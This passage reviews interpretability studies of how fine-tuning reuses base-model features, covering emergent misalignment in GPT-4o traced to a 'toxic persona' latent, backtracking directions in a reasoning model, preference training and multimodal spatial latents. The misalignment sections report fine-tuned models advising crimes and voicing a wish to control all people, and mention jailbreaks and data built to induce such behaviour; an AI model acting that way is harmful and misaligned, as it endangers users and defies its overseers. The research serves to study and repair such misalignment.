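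In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned, so the effect isn't just a loss of that training.

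To find the cause, the researchers trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. They then applied it, unchanged, to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. For each latent, they calculated how much its average activation had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} \left( f_i(x_t^{\text{after}}) - f_i(x_t^{\text{before}}) \right)$$

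Here $E$ contains the tokens of 44 test prompts, such as "hey I feel bored", without the system message. The researchers averaged the rise over nine misaligned models and numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average rise.

A rise in a latent's activation doesn't show that the latent causes anything, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and adjusted the steering strength for each so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents that strongly controlled misalignment.

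Latent #10 had the largest effect. In web text like that used for pretraining, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a transcript of German airmen joking about their attacks in the Second World War. In chat logs, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's rules. It responds most to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character, and its peak activation is higher on these than on other jailbreaks 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Most of the other nine respond to sarcasm or fiction, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

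Steering the original GPT-4o by adding the toxic persona direction made it express a wish for unlimited control over the lives of all people. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models reduced their misaligned behavior. The increase in this latent's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplified the characters who would give it, so the model took on the rest of their behaviour.

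This is better evidence of reuse than the study of refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B, because Wang and colleagues read the ordinary text on which the latent fires, and its meaning there fits the new behaviour. The steering test favours latents with villainous meanings, because those make a model sound like a villain. This weakens the case for latent #573, the lowest-ranked of the ten, more than the case for latent #10, which ranked tenth out of 2.1 million before anyone tested its effect. A more serious worry, as with any base-model SAE, is that the latent might be responding to a new direction that overlaps with the old one. Subtracting the latent's direction would then remove part of the new direction.

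Another experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable, so the researchers added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o and measured how probable the training answers became. Adding the direction raised the probability of the answers in every set of incorrect advice and lowered it in almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice could therefore have made the training answers more probable just by strengthening a feature the model already had. The experiment doesn't prove that this happened, but it suggests that fine-tuning didn't need to create a new direction.

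Wang and colleagues directly showed feature drift, meaning that a base-model latent became more active on the same prompts after fine-tuning. We can only infer that it fires on new inputs, because its average activation can also rise when it fires more strongly on its old triggers. The inference is plausible for prompts like "hey I feel bored", which should hardly activate a feature for villains in a normal assistant. Later layers probably didn't need to change much, since the latent's direction already caused malicious answers in the original GPT-4o.

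Latent #10 can also become more active without any visible change in behaviour. It was already more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, but the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only once bad answers made up about 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

### The same search in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared each misaligned model with a version fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to medical or legal content would cancel out.

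They chose 126 latents whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment, and steering with 25 of these made the well-behaved models misaligned. The strongest, a Gemma 3 latent for harmful jailbreak characters, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Steering with random latents from the same pool of the 200 most changed had almost no effect, so a large rise in activity did not guarantee that a latent could cause misalignment. Even among the chosen latents, the size of the rise did not predict the effect of steering.

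The top latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 could make a well-behaved model misaligned, but suppressing them did not reliably fix models that fine-tuning had made misaligned. Evidently, a feature can be able to produce a behaviour without being the reason a particular model shows it. Attribution is meant to help find the features that are the reason. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found more latents that could steer misbehaviour when they ranked latents by attribution to bad answers than when they ranked them by activity. But these extra latents may not cause the misaligned model's behaviour either, so researchers still need to test whether suppressing them repairs the model.

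Some features became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several of the latents whose activity fell most in GPT-4o were for helpful assistants and were causally linked to good behaviour. Vetter and colleagues found similar latents in the open models. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, amplifying a latent for statements about being an assistant cut the rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken one inherited character while strengthening another.

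Vetter and colleagues also looked for text that might have taught the models these features. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the latents that caused misalignment. The top documents were often about villains, manipulation and domination. Fine-tuning a model on a latent's top 1,000 documents made that latent more active in 21 of 23 cases.

But human-written documents did not make the models coherently malicious, even when the researchers cleaned them and paired them with matching user requests. The researchers then had a language model write new requests and answers inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning on these made up to 10.4% of answers misaligned. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. On this view, the villain feature has to be active when the assistant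 is speaking, not just more active in general.

Most of the runs on human text made the models much less coherent, which may have hidden some misalignment and makes the comparison with synthetic text less reliable. The Llama and Qwen dictionaries also came from instruction-tuned models, so they show that the features existed before the harmful fine-tuning but not that the features came from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method only finds changes in existing features, and suggest that crosscoders might reveal new ones.

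### A direction that makes only the reasoning model say "Wait"

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. They often backtrack, stopping partway to try something else, and frequently start this with "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

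They collected 300 pieces of reasoning from the fine-tuned model and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran both models on this text and recorded the residual stream at layer 10. For each model $M$, they computed a direction

$$v^M = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x_t^M - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} x_t^M ,$$

where $B$ contains positions shortly before backtracking and $A$ contains comparable positions throughout the text. The best positions were 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The direction therefore reflects something that comes before the word "Wait", not the word itself.

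The researchers added each direction to each model while it was writing:

| Direction computed from | Effect on the base model | Effect on the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two directions worked about equally well in the reasoning model, and their cosine similarity was 0.74. The base model's direction did not directly raise the logits of "wait" or "but", so later layers must turn it into backtracking. Directions computed from other parts of the reasoning, such as deductive steps, had much weaker effects. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" somewhat more often, so a small part of the effect may be a general response to disturbance.

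This is the clearest sign in these studies that fine-tuning can change what a feature causes. The same vector, added at the same layer, causes backtracking in one model but not the other, so the difference must arise after the vector enters the residual stream. Steering with the toxic persona latent, by contrast, already worked before the harmful fine-tuning.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the later layers' weights are responsible. Suppose a neuron in a later layer promotes "Wait" when its total input is above 5. The backtracking direction contributes 3, and a feature for step-by-step reasoning contributes 3 more. If the reasoning feature is active only in the reasoning model, adding the backtracking direction will promote "Wait" only in that model, even if the neuron is identical in both. Fine-tuning would then have changed which features fire together, not how later layers use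 the backtracking direction.

Similarly, the study of transcoder adapters in Qwen2.5-Math-7B found that features for hesitation had little effect unless other features, active on the prompt's formatting, were also present. Joining the reasoning model's layers up to layer 10 to the base model's later layers could separate the two explanations. If adding the direction to this hybrid caused backtracking, the other active features would be enough to explain the result.

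It is also unclear what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues found it was active in many contexts, it didn't reliably indicate when the model would backtrack, and steering needed at least moderate strength. They suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one pair of models.

The base model's direction came from text that the reasoning model had written. The base model evidently represents something just before the text changes course, perhaps that a line of reasoning isn't working, but we can't infer from this when the same signal appears in ordinary prose. The new effect is well supported. We know much less about whether fine-tuning also changed what activates the direction, because the study did not compare when it is active in the two models.

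### Preference training

Developers also train chat models on judgements about which answers are better. Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how one such method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), affects a model's toxic features. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as toxic features becoming harder to detect in the early layers and shifting to later ones. If the features remained in later layers, DPO had not erased them. Wang and colleagues cite the 2024 study as evidence that fine-tuning repurposes existing mechanisms.

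Sinha and colleagues compared six preference-training methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers call these "base" models, but the models had already been trained for chat, so the comparison covers only a later stage of fine-tuning.

They first trained a linear probe on the difference between a model's activations for a preferred answer and for a rejected one. The probe had to identify the preferred answer, so guessing would be right half the time. The differences between methods on Llama 3.2 3B are typical. The last column shows the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and problem-solving that a language model grades out of 10.

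| Training method | Probe accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 6.33 |
| PPO | 84.7% | 6.23 |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 6.62 |
| DPO | 80.3% | 6.45 |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 2.12 |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 6.36 |
| KTO | 95.8% | 6.31 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that KTO and GRPO strengthen the model's representation of preferences, while DPO and ORPO weaken it. They attribute the weakening to objectives that directly compare the probabilities of two answers. But SimPO, which learns from the same fixed pairs of answers as DPO, left the probe's accuracy unchanged. Some of KTO's advantage may come from its data. It used a version of the dataset in which good and bad answers aren't paired, and the researchers apparently took the examples for its probe from that version too.

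They then looked for changes in a single inherited feature. For each starting model, they trained an SAE, picked the latent with the highest average activation on meaningful words, and measured it in every model trained from that starting model. It remained the most active latent on average after every kind of training. In Llama and Qwen, ORPO made it much weaker, which they interpret as suppression of features related to preferences.

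This is the simplest form of feature drift, a change in strength, but we can learn little about preferences from it. The researchers don't report what the latents represent. ORPO also badly damaged the Llama model, whose MT-Bench score fell from 6.33 to 2.12, and it lowered Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. In the third model, SmolLM3, ORPO did little damage and the latent stayed about as active as before, so the weaker activations may be a symptom of the damage. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, which could explain the damage regardless of its objective.

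Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to make sense of. It gives the SAE dictionaries 4,096 latents, yet it tracks latents with indices such as 15,132. It reports that ORPO reduced the typical activation in Qwen by 400%, although a non-negative activation can't fall by more than 100%.

Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders on each starting model and its preference-trained versions. They found that most latents were shared, but that DPO rotated many of these and ORPO shortened many of their decoder vectors in the trained model.

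The crosscoders are less useful for counting new features. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a latent counted as specific to the trained model if its relative norm was above 0.5, so a latent whose decoder vector was only slightly longer in the trained model would count as new. Minder and colleagues required the vector to be five times as long, which corresponds to a relative norm of 0.83. About 95% of the latents never fired. The researchers also often compared different methods at different layers. In Llama, for example, the crosscoder for DPO covered layers 12–14 and the one for KTO covered layers 23–25. Since a feature's direction can vary by layer within one model, some of the differences between methods may be differences between layers.

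For preference training, the evidence is a change in strength and a measured rotation. The researchers ran no causal tests, so their claim that the rotation interferes with how the model represents preferences is an inference.

### Language features that respond to pictures

Language models trained to accept images typically use an image encoder to turn a picture into vectors. A small network called a projector then converts these vectors into tokens, which the language model processes along with the user's question. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-More, a model of this kind built on Llama 3.1 8B.

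They used a version of stage-wise diffing, which follows numbered latents through successive stages of training. They continued training existing SAEs for Llama on LLaVA-More's activations for 50,000 questions about images, then compared each latent's decoder vector before and after.

The old dictionaries adapted much better to the words of the question than to the image tokens. SAEs trained on the words left an average of 0.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.7% for those trained on the image tokens. On image tokens, the latents in early layers also rotated a lot, so the researchers couldn't be confident that a latent with the same number still represented the same feature. They therefore analysed only the words, which is sensible but makes reuse easier to find, because new features for images may be most common on the image tokens.

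A latent counted as adapted if it was active on questions about images and its cosine was among the lowest 25%. About 5% of all latents met both conditions. To find adapted latents involved in spatial reasoning, the researchers looked for those that fired more often on questions with words like "left" or "behind". They then replaced each question with a general request to describe where the objects were, and discarded latents that stopped firing, which would exclude any that responded only to the word "behind".

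To check whether the remaining latents mattered, the researchers removed their directions from the activations on the question's words. They measured accuracy on questions about the spatial relation that each latent seemed to represent, and on general questions about images. These are four of the largest effects, in percentage points:

| Relation | Spatial questions | General questions | Spatial questions, random latents removed |
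|---|---|---|---|
| Above | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Across from | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Below | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| At the right side of | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |

The model uses these directions to answer questions about where things are. To estimate which attention heads activate the latents, the researchers replaced the image tokens with an average that contained no spatial detail, then multiplied the resulting change in each head's activations by the gradient of the latent's strength. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for much of the effect, so image information seems to reach the latents through a small number of heads. Several of these heads contributed to more than one spatial latent. When the question asked whether one object was on top of another, one of them attended to the relevant part of the picture.

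If these latents represent features inherited from Llama, they must have new triggers, because the original Llama never received an image. In the other studies, researchers had to establish that a feature fired in a new context, whereas here it is uncertain whether the features were inherited at all.

The rotation doesn't establish that fine-tuning changed the model's features. An SAE's latents can rotate when its training text changes, even if the language model has not changed in the relevant way, which is why Bricken and colleagues designed stage-wise diffing with two routes. Naghashyar and colleagues changed the model and the text in a single step. Their short questions about pictures differ from the text used to train the original SAEs, and they did not train a comparison SAE on the original Llama's activations for the same questions. The 25% cut-off is also relative, so a quarter of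 the latents would fall below it even if none had rotated much. On the words of the questions, most latents stayed closely aligned with the original dictionary.

A feature for "above" could have started responding to pictures without rotating, and the filter would then have discarded it. The latents that passed could be old spatial features that rotated, or old latents that came to represent something new during the SAE's additional training.

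The most direct check would be to look up each latent in the original Llama dictionary. If the latent for "above" already fired on text describing shelves and ceilings, fine-tuning probably connected an existing spatial concept to the image. Naghashyar and colleagues describe what the latents respond to only in LLaVA-More, so there is good evidence that the latents respond to images and affect the answers, but that they were inherited from Llama is still an inference.
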